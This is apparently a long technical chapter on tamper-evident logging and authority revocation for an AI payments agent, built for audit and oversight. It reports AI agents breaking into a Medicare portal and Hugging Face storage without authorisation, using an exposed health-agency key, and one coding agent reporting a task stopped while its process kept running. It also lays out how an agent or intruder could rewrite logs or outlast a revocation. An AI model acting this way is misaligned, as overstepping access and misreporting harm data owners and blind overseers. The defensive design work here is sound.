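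A tamper-proof log would be impossible to change. Storage that blocks overwriting and deletion comes close, but someone usually controls the hardware, the account or the retention settings. A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. It cannot restore the original entries, so the company still needs copies.

For the accounts agent, the company has to consider three adversaries. The agent itself may try to hide a mistake, or follow a planted instruction to do so. It should have no access to the log, so it would have to break in first. An outside intruder controls the log's machine only from the moment of the break-in, and gets only the keys stored there at that time. The log's operator, meaning the company or one of its administrators, has controlled the machine and its keys from the start, so some methods that work against an intruder do nothing against the operator.

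### Linking each entry to the one before

In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint of the previous entry:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), i, record_i)

Here H is a hash function, i is the entry's number and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Kodathala's gateway builds its log this way using SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 32-byte hashes.

In a toy version of the chain, each record is just an amount in euros, h_0 is 0, and H is the last three digits of 3 × h_(i−1) + i + amount. The log holds payments of 600, 1,840 and 720 euros, and then someone changes the second amount to 1,480.

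| Entry | Original amount | Stored fingerprint | Amount after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 601 | 600 | 601 |
| 2 | 1,840 | 645 | 1,480 | 285 |
| 3 | 720 | 658 | 720 | 578 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 285 for entry 2, but the log has 645. If the intruder replaces 645 with 285, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the auditor gets 578 and the log has 658. If the intruder replaces that value too, the false log passes the auditor's check.

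The toy function would be useless in practice because changing 1,840 to 2,840 leaves the fingerprint at 645. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

Kodathala's checker reports the first break in the chain and its type: a missing number, a wrong link to the previous row, or a row that doesn't match its own fingerprint. This helps an investigator distinguish a deletion from an edit.

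Cutting off the end of the log takes even less work than rewriting it. If the intruder deletes entry 3, the other two entries still form a valid chain. Restoring yesterday's backup has the same effect, because yesterday's log was also valid.

### Fingerprints kept outside the company

An external anchor is a copy of the log's current fingerprint kept where the log's operator cannot change it. Suppose the company sends its outside auditor "3 entries, fingerprint 658" after the third payment. The rewritten log ends in 578 and the shortened log has only two entries, so the auditor can detect both changes. One anchor protects all earlier entries because the fingerprint depends on each of them.

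The anchor does not protect entries written after it. If the company sends one every midnight, an intruder who breaks in at 23:00 can rewrite the last 23 hours of entries.

An anchor might have helped METR investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI copied the agents' stored messages only after agents had gained administrator access to the storage system. With a fingerprint taken before agents gained that access, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the messages stored up to then.

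The company's own signature cannot serve as an anchor, because the company can also sign the rewritten log. Kodathala suggests storage locked against deletion, or a public log run by someone else. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) compare several options, including timestamping services and public blockchains (shared ledgers that no single party controls). They consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. If two organisations have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. They see the case for a blockchain when the parties to a dispute never agreed whom to trust.

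The accounts agent's company already has an outside auditor, so anchoring the log with a nightly message to that auditor would probably be enough. The auditor should treat a missing or late message as a finding, since an operator who wants time to rewrite the log could delay the message.

### Keys that the logger erases

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to protect entries written before a break-in, even if no anchor covers them yet. The goal is that an attacker who captures the logging machine cannot read those entries, or change or destroy them undetected.

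The basic method uses a secret key that changes after every entry. The logger and a trusted outsider, such as the auditor, start with the same key K_1. For entry i, the logger uses K_i to compute an authentication code, which is a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce. The logger then computes the next key and erases the current one:

K_(i+1) = H(K_i)

An intruder who breaks in after entry 500 finds K_501 on the machine. The intruder can compute K_502 and every later key, but cannot run the hash function backwards to get K_500 or any earlier key, so cannot produce a valid code for an altered entry 400. The auditor can check every code by starting from K_1. If the logger also encrypts each entry under a key derived from K_i, the intruder cannot read the old entries either.

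With this method, the intruder who arrives at 23:00 can no longer rewrite the day's earlier payments. The intruder can still write false entries from then on, or delete the most recent entries and stop the log. To detect a shortened log, the auditor needs to know that an anchor or a closing entry should be there.

Erasing keys doesn't prevent the operator from forging entries, because the operator could have copied K_1 on the first day. An auditor who holds K_1 could do the same. Later designs use public-key signatures, which anyone can check without being able to create them.

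### Proving one entry without sending the whole log

Suppose Müller Papier wants proof that the entry for invoice 4471 is in the anchored log. A hash chain proof would need data for every entry between that one and the anchor. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining fingerprints in pairs until only one is left.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. Call their fingerprints L1, L2, L3 and L4. The log computes

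P = H(L1, L2), Q = H(L3, L4), T = H(P, Q)

T is the tree head, and the company anchors it. A change to any record changes T.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. To prove that record 3 is there, the log supplies L4 and P. The supplier computes L3 from the record, combines it with L4 to get Q, and combines P with Q to get T. If the result matches the anchored head, the record is in the log. This proof needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes:

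20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier one. Suppose the auditor saw the log when it held two records and its head was P. The log now holds four records and its head is T. The log supplies Q, and the auditor checks that H(P, Q) = T. If the operator had altered record 1 in between, the new tree would contain a different value in place of P, and the operator could not find a Q that satisfies H(P, Q) = T.

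Crosby and Wallach built the design in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) around such challenges. They assumed that the logger might be dishonest and that auditors would keep asking it to prove that old entries were still present and that the log was consistent with its earlier versions. In their benchmarks, the design handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second, far more than a company with 50 payments a night needs. The proofs only detect tampering if someone requests them. Google, in its guide to such structures, expects ordinary users to make the quick checks and a few dedicated auditors to download the whole dataset for the rest.

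Certificate Transparency applies the idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Issuers submit the certificates to public logs, where a site's owner can discover one that someone else obtained in the site's name.

Steele, Birkholz and colleagues define a standard format for both kinds of proof in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*. Their sample consistency proof uses six hashes, or 192 bytes, to cover a log's growth from 20 to 104 entries. They recommend that software return a single yes or no for the whole check, because a program might otherwise accept a valid signature on an invalid proof. They also warn that a proof can reveal the size of the log. If a company kept a separate log of denied payments, a supplier who received a proof about one of them would learn how many payments the company had denied.

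### Different logs for different readers

An operator who controls the log from the start can keep two versions and show them to different readers. For example, the auditor's version could show that the company paid invoice 4471 after the finance employee approved it, while the version for the employee's lawyer shows no approval. Each version has its own tree and its own valid proofs, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) calls this equivocation.

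The two readers would expose it by comparing tree heads, because two different logs of the same length have different heads. Readers rarely know about each other, so independent witnesses can compare for them. Whenever the log grows, the operator sends each witness the new head and a consistency proof from the last head the witness signed. The witness signs the new head only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any head that lacks enough signatures.

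Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. Any two groups of k witnesses have at least

2k − n

members in common. To get two conflicting heads accepted, the operator needs all the common members to sign both. With five witnesses and four required signatures, at least three would have to cheat. With three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. The higher requirement has a price, because the log could no longer get new heads accepted if two of the five witnesses were offline.

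*Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes an older, related scheme in which services that distrust each other link their histories. The company and its bank could exchange fingerprints of their logs every night, and each could store the other's fingerprint in its own log. Neither could then change its earlier entries without contradicting the fingerprint held by the other.

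### The cost of Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine a hash chain, Merkle trees and a blockchain anchor in a logging system for agents. Its recorder intercepts each tool call and writes an entry covering the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It stores sensitive contents separately and builds the chain from fixed-size summaries that include a fingerprint of those contents.

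After a set number of entries, 100 in most of the tests, the recorder closes a batch called an epoch. It builds a Merkle tree over the batch and combines the tree's head M_t with the result for the previous batch:

R_t = H(M_t, R_(t−1))

The blockchain stores only R_t and a link to the previous result. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's link no longer matches the result before it.

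The researchers measured 10,000 synthetic events on one machine. The median entry took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, while plain logging took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes. The system therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the researchers describe the full 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes as what it adds. Closing a batch took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to sign the blockchain transaction. A replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed the same pattern, with lower times.

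The table gives the paper's projected anchoring costs for 100,000 events at one event a second. The projections are based on the computation measured for 100 transactions on a test network, multiplied by assumed fees. A second-layer network bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum, a large public blockchain.

| Entries per anchor | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second-layer network |
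|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

The batch size of 100 would be too large for a company with 50 payments a night, because at one log entry per payment a batch would take two nights to fill. At the same fees, anchoring every night regardless of the number of entries would cost less than a dollar a year on the second-layer network and about $2,500 on Ethereum.

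To test detection, the researchers tampered with the log at ten positions.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With the blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second, self-consistent log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because each entry's fingerprint is stored in the next entry and the last entry has no next one. The Merkle tree caught those changes because the 10,000 entries divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last entry was always in a closed batch. A real log usually ends in an unfinished batch, whose entries do not yet have this protection.

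The first three rows also describe a careless attacker who leaves the old fingerprints in place. The last row is closer to what a capable operator would do, and only the anchor detected it. Even with the anchor, the reader has to know which blockchain identity belongs to the recorder. Otherwise, an operator could run two recorders under two identities and direct each reader to a different one.

Agents keep acting when the blockchain is unavailable, which leaves a longer stretch of the log unprotected. An anchor also doesn't preserve the records. If the company loses every copy of them, the blockchain proves only that a log existed.

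### Erasing contents without breaking the chain

Privacy law may require the company to erase personal details from the log, but deleting a row would break the chain. In Kodathala's gateway, each row's fingerprint covers the decision and a hash of the contents, but not the encrypted contents themselves, which sit in separate columns. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears those columns, marks the row as redacted and adds an entry recording the redaction. The chain still verifies because the decision and the hash haven't changed.

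After the erasure, an auditor can confirm that the mediation point allowed request R-90312 but cannot read the employee's instruction. If the company added a random value before hashing, to stop anyone from confirming a guess at the contents, it must erase that value too.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so the company can show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without exposing the others. The system derives each entry's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret, which makes entries harder to erase. Deleting an entry's key doesn't erase the entry while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can recompute the deleted key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must destroy or replace the batch key. The same reasoning applies to the master secret, because anyone who has it can recompute the batch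 key. An independent random key for each entry would be simpler to erase, but the company would have to store more keys.

Either way, the erasure has to include the backups. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their method satisfies European data protection law, under which the remaining metadata could also count as personal data. The company should also keep everything needed for a re-run until the audits are over.

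### The SCITT standard

The Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) architecture by Birkholz and colleagues defines a common way to put signed statements on a log that others can check. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as a standards-track document in June 2026, so it has a firmer status than the individual drafts on agent records. The receipt format by Steele and colleagues has also been published. A companion interface for submitting statements, edited by Birkholz, was still waiting for final editing in late August 2026.

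An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can verify the receipt offline. The service must also put its registration policies on the log and keep enough information for auditors to repeat its checks. For confidential records, the issuer can register a hash instead of the contents.

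The standard was written for software supply chain records, such as lists of a program's components, but its building blocks can be used for other records too. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) applies it to agents. At the end of each session, the component that enforces the policy signs a summary of the session's decisions. At the strictest of three levels, the component must register the summary with a transparency service before it confirms that the session has closed. Sato's proposal is an individual draft from one company and expires on 9 December 2026.

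A company that buys a SCITT service still has to ask how readers would discover a second version of the log. The SCITT architecture requires that everyone with access be able to see the same sequence of entries, but other documents cover the security of particular data structures. A receipt proves only that the issuer made the statement, so if the payment service had recorded 1,480 euros instead of 1,840 from the beginning, the false entry would still have received a valid receipt.

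### Events that nobody recorded

The chain, the tree and the anchor protect only entries that exist, so none of them can reveal an event that nobody wrote to the log. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, and their linked batches reveal a missing batch but not an event left out of a batch.

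Sato numbers every session and advises auditors to treat gaps in the sequence as a sign of suppressed sessions. However, a suppressed session leaves no gap if the enforcing component never assigned it a number. At the least strict level, that component can be a library inside the application, and Sato describes resistance to suppression at that level as only probabilistic.

Omissions are harder to hide if the mediation point records the intention to pay before it sends the payment, and the outcome afterwards. If someone suppresses the outcome, the intention remains in the log without one, and an auditor can ask the bank what happened. Sato's design also compares each declared intention with the actual change. If they don't match, it stops the session until a person resolves the mismatch.

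This works better if the payment service refuses to act without proof that the log holds the intention. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to accept a signed statement only if they can find a receipt from a service they trust. The payment service could likewise reject any grant that arrives without a receipt for the exact frozen request. An attacker would then have to compromise both the log and the payment service to make an unrecorded payment through that service.

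A payment that bypasses the service will appear only on the bank statement, so the company still needs to compare the statement with the log. It should also check that each recorded payment matches one debit. This comparison can't reveal a suppressed denial, because the bank has no record of a request that the mediation point refused.

The company needs evidence from the sender's side to find a missing denial. A network device outside the operator's control could count the requests that reach the mediation point, and an auditor could compare that count with the number of records. Kodathala's gateway also issues a receipt for each message it accepts from a user. The receipt is a QR code that survives being forwarded or captured in a screenshot. In tests under eight conditions, including compression and cropping, an average of 94% of receipts verified. If the finance employee has a receipt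 for an instruction that is missing from the log, the entry was removed or never written. However, checking a receipt requires a secret key, so the receipt is weaker evidence in a dispute with whoever runs the gateway.

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as a future improvement, specialised hardware that would produce a signed statement of which program is running. An outsider could compare that statement with the published version of the gateway, which would make it harder for an operator to switch off recording unnoticed. The hardware would not cover actions that never reach the gateway.

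### Tampering with a copy on purpose

The company can test whether its checks detect tampering by altering a copy of the log. One person makes the changes and keeps a private list of them. Another runs the checks, using the anchor fetched directly from the outside holder rather than from the log's server. An untouched copy must pass, since a checker that rejects everything would also appear to catch every change.

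The table gives the expected results if the tester leaves the stored fingerprints as they were, except in the second row.

| Change to the copy | Chain alone | Chain and external anchor | Comparison with the bank statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the amount of a payment | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Alter the amount and recompute all later fingerprints | Missed | Detected if the entry is older than the anchor | Detected |
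| Delete a payment from the middle | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Swap two entries | Detected | Detected | Missed, unless the bank's times contradict the new order |
| Cut off the last ten entries | Missed | Detected for entries older than the anchor | Detected for payments |
| Restore yesterday's backup | Missed | Detected if the anchor is newer than the backup | Detected for payments made since |
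| Suppress the entry for a payment | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Suppress the entry for a denial | Missed | Missed | Missed, so compare with the sender's count |

The last two tests need a test version of the mediation point that skips the log write, because the real one should deny any payment it cannot log. One-cent payments are again enough for these tests.

The tester should also log in as the log's administrator and try to change or delete the anchor. If that succeeds, the anchor column gives no protection against the operator. To test for split views, the tester gives each of two readers a different valid log of the same length and has them follow their normal procedure. If neither reader compares heads or looks for witness signatures, both logs will pass.

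The company should record how long the checks took to detect each change. If it anchors the log nightly but compares it with the bank statement only weekly, a suppressed payment could go unnoticed for seven days, and the money may be unrecoverable by then.

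## How quickly authority can be withdrawn

Once the company discovers a payment that nobody logged, it has to stop the agent from making another. An administrator can withdraw the agent's permission in seconds, but payments may not stop at once, because other machines may still have a copy of the permission and some requests may already be on their way to the bank.

The exposure window runs from the first misuse of an authority to the last effect that the authority makes possible. It is the sum of four delays:

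W = t_detect + t_decide + t_spread + t_end

Here t_detect is the time until someone discovers the misuse, t_decide is the time until someone revokes the authority, t_spread is the time until the revocation reaches every enforcement point, and t_end is the time until cached permissions and running work end. An enforcement point is any component that accepts or refuses requests, such as the mediation point, a network gateway or the payment service.

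Suppose the company finds the payment after four days, the treasurer takes two hours to act, the revocation reaches the payment service in 30 seconds, and the service's cached permission lasts another five minutes. The window is a little over four days, but better revocation technology could shorten it by less than six minutes. Those minutes matter more when the agent works fast or someone discovers the misuse early.

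### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it about spending on medicines as part of internal training and evaluation. The model found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its own response.

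Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The times below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time. In UTC, the access happened on 18 June.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The model enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the access by this date | Up to 54 days |
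| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, keeps for security tips from the public | About 29 days |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep | 35.5 hours |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline | About 4 days |

The whole sequence took nearly 89 days. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing billions of earlier runs and found the access. The news took another month to reach people who could close the portal. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September and shut the portal that evening, so a faster way to shut it would have saved a few hours at most.

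The model had not needed a credential to get in, so closing the portal was the nearest equivalent to revocation. The weakness remained open for 89 days, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had kept its access.

OpenAI's two accounts also differ on whether the model accessed credentials, which affects what the agency had to revoke. In the September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that it had. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. If an agent has read a password or key, closing the route it used is not enough, because the credential may work elsewhere. The agency would have to replace each one.

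### Four ways to spread a revocation

Many services accept self-contained tokens. The token itself states what its holder may do and when it expires, and the service can check the signature without contacting the issuer. If the company revokes the agent's authority, nothing in the token changes. With five minutes left and ten requests a second, the agent could make up to

5 × 60 × 10 = 3,000

more requests. A rolling cap on payments would limit the money lost, but it would not stop the agent from reading 3,000 confidential records.

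The simplest way to shorten the delay in withdrawing authority is to issue short-lived tokens. Another is for the service to ask the issuer on every request whether the token is still active, using the query defined in the internet standard RFC 7662. The standard lets services cache the answer, which reduces traffic but means a revoked token can keep working until the cached answer expires.

With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the identifiers of cancelled tokens, and each enforcement point downloads a new copy at regular intervals. The issuer can also push an event to the enforcement points as soon as it revokes something. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how to send such events between services. Its companion, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines specific events, including one for a revoked session.

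The table applies illustrative settings to an agent that makes ten requests a second with a token that has five minutes left.

| Mechanism | Requests still possible | Extra traffic | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | 3,000 | One renewal per token | The agent works until the token expires |
| Status query on every request | About one | Ten queries a second | Every request fails |
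| Status query, answer cached for 30 seconds | 300 | One query every 30 seconds | The agent works until the cached answer expires |
| Revocation list, downloaded every minute | 600 | One download a minute for each enforcement point | The agent works until the list reaches its maximum age |
| Pushed event, received after two seconds | 20 | One message per enforcement point | The event does not arrive, and the token may work until it expires |

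Pushed events arrive quickly and use few resources, but an absence of events could mean either that nobody has revoked anything or that the connection has failed. An enforcement point therefore needs a regular signal that the connection still works, and a rule for what to do when that signal stops.

He and Yu's airlock design uses a single number, the revocation epoch, in place of a revocation list. The broker has no list to search, but raising the number means that legitimate work also needs new certificates. In their prototype, 95% of updates reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds. All the brokers ran on one workstation, so this figure excludes the network delays that a company with several sites would have.

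He and Yu also distinguish revocation, which stops the broker from using certificates that the airlock has already issued, from suspension, which stops the airlock from issuing new ones for a class of action, a service or a region. The company usually needs both, because the accounts agent can apply for a new certificate a second after its old ones are revoked, and suspension alone leaves existing certificates working.

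### Measured delays at cloud providers

Revocation can take far longer at a large provider. Aikido Security tested how long Google API keys, the secrets that let programs use Google's services, keep working after deletion. Help Net Security's *Deleted Google API keys keep working for up to 23 minutes* describes how the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. In ten trials over two days, deleted keys worked for up to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. SC Media reports that Google's console had indicated that deletion was immediate.

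Hackread's *Deleted Google API Keys Remain Active up to 23 Minutes, Study Finds* attributes the delay to eventual consistency, meaning that an update spreads gradually across a provider's servers. One server may reject a deleted key while another still accepts it, so a thief can keep retrying until a request succeeds. At ten requests a second, a thief could make 13,800 attempts in 23 minutes, though some would reach servers that already had the update.

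The delay depends heavily on the type of credential. Google's service account keys, which identify a program rather than a person, stop working about five seconds after deletion, according to PPC Land's *deleted google api keys keep working for 23 minutes research shows*. Hackread mentions a four-second window that researcher Eduard Agavriloae found in Amazon's cloud service. These are small tests by different people, but the gap between five seconds for Google's service account keys and 23 minutes for its API keys is large enough to influence which credential a company gives its agents.

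Google's logs can also make the investigation harder, because Aikido Security found that they group requests made with any deleted API key under a single "unknown" category. An investigator may be unable to tell whether a request came from a thief still trying the leaked key or from an old program using a different deleted key. The company whose key leaked can avoid this by recording at its own gateway which credential each request used.

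### The Trust Ratchet

Silverlock's Trust Ratchet removes authority before the agent receives the data it could misuse. The policy states in advance which events trigger the removal, so nobody has to detect an attack or decide what to do about it. Suppose the accounts agent needs the supplier register, which contains every supplier's bank details. Under the policy, the agent loses permission to send email before it receives the register, but it can still pay tonight's invoices.

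1. The agent asks for the register. The harness fetches it but keeps it out of the model's input.
2. A shared store records the task's remaining permissions and gives the new, narrower set a new version number. It processes one change at a time, so two simultaneous reads cannot overwrite each other's restrictions.
3. Each enforcement point stops using the old version and clears any decisions it has cached. The harness cancels work that began under the old permissions or waits for it to finish. The network closes open connections or authorises them again.
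4. Each enforcement point confirms that it has adopted the new version.
5. After the last confirmation, the harness gives the register to the model.

If the system must read streamed data to classify it, the harness holds back the whole response until the data is classified and the permissions are changed. A task that begins with material of unknown sensitivity either starts in the restricted state or does not start.

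During the task, authority can only shrink. When the harness renews the agent's credential, the system checks the current restrictions again, so a renewal cannot restore the email tool. Human approval cannot restore it either. If the company needs an email about the register, someone has to authorise a new task in a separate environment. Any protected data passed to that task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step lowers its classification.

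The slowest enforcement point determines how long the agent waits. If there are five enforcement points and each independently confirms 99.9% of changes, the share of protected reads that fail is

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The ratchet removes the delays that dominated the Medicare case, but only for events that the policy lists. Reading a false invoice, for example, might not count as a protected read, so the agent would still have the payment tool afterwards. Silverlock also expects a broad policy to deny some harmless work, particularly while the company's data classifications are coarse.

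### What can outlast a revocation

A sub-agent may hold its own credential. If the accounts agent gives its invoice matcher a token for the finance system, cancelling the accounts agent's token does not necessarily cancel the matcher's. The issuer has to record which credential came from which, and cancel all the descendants together. It should first refuse new credentials for the whole task, then cancel the existing ones. Otherwise, the accounts agent could start another sub-agent while the administrator is working through the list. As a fallback, no derived credential should expire later than its parent.

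Sato's draft defines audit events specifically for delegated authority. They record the revocation of a child agent, notices to the other agents that share its parent, and the effect on a group working towards a common goal. For example, if the invoice matcher loses its access, the accounts agent needs a warning that tonight's matches may be incomplete.

An open connection can also outlast the token that started it. Many services check a credential only when a program connects, so a database session opened at 21:00 may still answer queries at 23:00 even if the company revoked the token at 21:05. To prevent this, the service has to check the token on each query or close the session when it receives the revocation. The ratchet's third step handles this, but an ordinary revocation list doesn't, because the service doesn't consult the list once the session is open.

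Stopping an agent's task may not stop the program it started. Li and colleagues told three coding agents to stop background tasks, with five runs for each, and then checked the operating system's list of running processes. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its own list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the process by sending an interrupt to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them.

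The underlying problem was that a task's identifier can refer to a wrapper, a small program that starts the real one. Ending the wrapper leaves the real program running without a parent. If that program inherited a bank credential, it can keep using it after the agent reports that the task has stopped. Li and colleagues have notified the vendors and want the identifier to cover a process and everything it started. Until it does, the company can run each task in its own container, shut down the whole container and check from outside that nothing is left running.

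In another of their experiments, a scheduled task was still present when a Claude Code session resumed, although it did not run in that test. An administrator who ends a session should therefore also delete any scheduled tasks that would start a later one.

In He and Yu's design, a broker that cannot reach the revocation service and has no fresh revocation state refuses consequential actions, such as rolling back a release or changing a firewall. They also require a limit on how long a stored copy of that state remains usable. Without one, an intruder who controls part of the network could keep using a stolen permission by blocking the broker's revocation updates. With a maximum age of 60 seconds, an intruder sending ten requests a second could make at most 600. The broker records the revocation epoch it used for every decision, so an auditor can later tell whether it acted on old information.

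Revocation cannot undo a completed action. He and Yu's rule against executing a revoked certificate covers only certificates that the broker has not yet used. If the broker has already used a certificate, the ledger marks it for investigation and compensating actions, such as asking the bank to recall a payment. The last chance to stop the payment for invoice 4471 is the check just before the payment service sends it.

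Revocation may also leave a job half done. If the company stops the nightly run after 20 of its 50 payments, it needs a list showing which 20 were paid, which were not sent, and any whose outcome is unknown. Sato's draft has one event to record the partial state and another to record what someone decided to do about it. Anyone who simply restarted the run would depend on replay protection to avoid paying 20 suppliers twice.

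### Who may revoke and how authority returns

Revoking authority should be easier than granting it, because a mistaken revocation usually causes a delay, while a mistaken grant can cost money. In the invoice case, the finance employee should be able to cancel the run she started, the treasurer should be able to cancel all payments from account A, and an administrator should be able to revoke all of the agent's authority. None of them should need a second signature. The agent should be able to give up its own authority but not restore it.

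Software can also revoke authority, and faster than people can. He and Yu list several triggers and give each a limited response. When evidence goes stale, the airlock rejects new proposals in the affected area. If someone may have stolen a signing key, the company cancels pending certificates and replaces the key. A less drastic response is to send every action of a certain kind to a human. Narrow responses limit the damage from false alarms.

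The standards give less attention to restoring authority. According to Sato, CAEP's session-revoked signal does not specify how recovery works. The draft specifies a chain of linked events, from the revocation and the record of unfinished work, through human review, to the return of credentials and authority. During recovery, the system refuses any new grant for the agent, and returns an error giving the reason, until it records that the agent's authority has been restored. Otherwise, a scheduler could start the next invoice run with a new grant while investigators were still examining the previous run.

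The ratchet's requirement of a new task costs more work, but the new task does not inherit whatever text misled the old one.

In either case, the company should issue new credentials instead of reactivating old ones. Google's console has a button for restoring deleted credentials, which is useful after an accidental deletion. If the company deleted a key because it had leaked, restoring it would also restore access for anyone who has a copy.

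Emergencies create pressure to skip these controls, but He and Yu warn that an override outside the boundary removes the evidence and identity checks that make people accountable. They would send emergency actions through the same airlock, with narrower permissions, shorter-lived certificates and a compulsory review afterwards.

### Expiry alone or active revocation

Some designs, such as *HDP*, rely on expiry, which doesn't need a revocation list, a status query or a message that could get lost. Expiry also works before anyone has noticed a problem, and detection is often the longest delay. In another of the Australian incidents that IT-Online describes, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key to a Victorian health agency's reporting system and used it to retrieve data. A key that expired within minutes would probably have been useless by the time the agents found it.

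Automatic renewal can cancel this advantage. If the issuer replaces a five-minute token every five minutes without checking whether the task should continue, the agent has permanent access in practice. Silverlock therefore sets a maximum task lifetime that renewals cannot extend.

Shortening token lifetimes adds little load compared with checking a token's status on every request. Suppose 1,000 agents each make ten requests a second. Checking every request takes 10,000 status queries a second, whereas renewing tokens takes about three renewals a second with a five-minute lifetime and about 33 with a 30-second lifetime. The shorter lifetime reduces the maximum number of requests each agent can make after its authority is withdrawn from 3,000 to 300.

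Shorter token lifetimes make agents less tolerant of issuer outages. An agent that renews its five-minute token halfway through always has at least two and a half minutes left, so a two-minute outage doesn't interrupt it. If tokens last 30 seconds and agents still renew them halfway through, any outage longer than 15 seconds will stop some agents.

The 3,000 requests are an argument for active revocation, and so is the possibility that a policy changes a minute after the system issues a token. But if every request requires a status query, an outage at the issuer also stops the agent.

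The company can choose a different method for each action. It should check the revocation state just before each payment, because a payment is hard to recover and the nightly run's 50 queries add almost no load. Reading the approved-invoice list does little harm, so access to it can rely on token expiry. Confidential records are harder to protect, because an agent can read them quickly and a disclosure is permanent. Short-lived tokens combined with pushed revocation events suit them best, since the event usually stops the agent within seconds and the token still expires soon if the event is lost.

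### Measuring the last accepted request

The company can measure the technical part of the exposure window by revoking a test grant while the system is busy:

1. Start several parallel clients at every enforcement point, using harmless requests such as reading a test record. Include a second grant that nobody will revoke, to rule out an outage.
2. Revoke the first grant and note the time by one clock that all the measurements share.
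3. Keep sending requests until well after the longest token and cache should have expired. A single refusal proves little, because the next request may reach a server that has not yet received the update.
4. For each enforcement point, record the time from the revocation to the last request it accepted, and confirm at the target that the request had its effect.

The clients must send requests often enough to measure short delays. At one request a minute, a four-second delay and a 50-second delay can look the same.

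The company should report the maximum delay for each enforcement point, because an attacker benefits from the slowest one. In the tests of Google's keys, the median would have understated the longest delay by about seven minutes. Even the maximum may be too low. If ten trials are independent and conditions stay the same, the next trial has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding them all.

The next step is to repeat the test under harder conditions.

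| Condition | Acceptable result |
|---|---|
| One enforcement point has no connection to the revocation service | It accepts nothing after its stored revocation state reaches the maximum age |
| Sub-agents are active, and the parent tries to start another just after the revocation | Every derived credential stops within the stated maximum, and the new sub-agent gets none |
| A database session is open | The session closes or refuses the next query |
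| A background process is running, and another job is due in ten minutes | No process remains in the operating system's list, and the job does not start |
| A payment is waiting for its final check | The payment service sends nothing |

When the company restores the agent's authority, the tester should present the old token, the old sub-agent credentials and any unused certificates again. The system must reject all of them and accept the new grant.

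## Testing the whole boundary and reading the results

The boundary around the accounts agent could pass every test of inspection, denial, replay protection, logging and revocation and still let an unauthorized payment through, because each test breaks one thing while everything else works, and real faults overlap. For example, an administrator might restore a backup because the log has failed, on the same evening that the treasurer revokes the agent's authority.

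### How sound parts fail together

Suppose the payment service completes its final check on invoice 4471, the treasurer revokes the agent's authority half a second later, and the payment leaves half a second after that. The check was correct when it ran and the revocation took effect immediately, but the payment still went out. He and Yu acknowledge this gap in KedgeFlow. A revocation stops any request whose final check comes later, but not one that has already passed. A treasurer who thinks "revoked" means no more money will leave may stop watching the account too soon.

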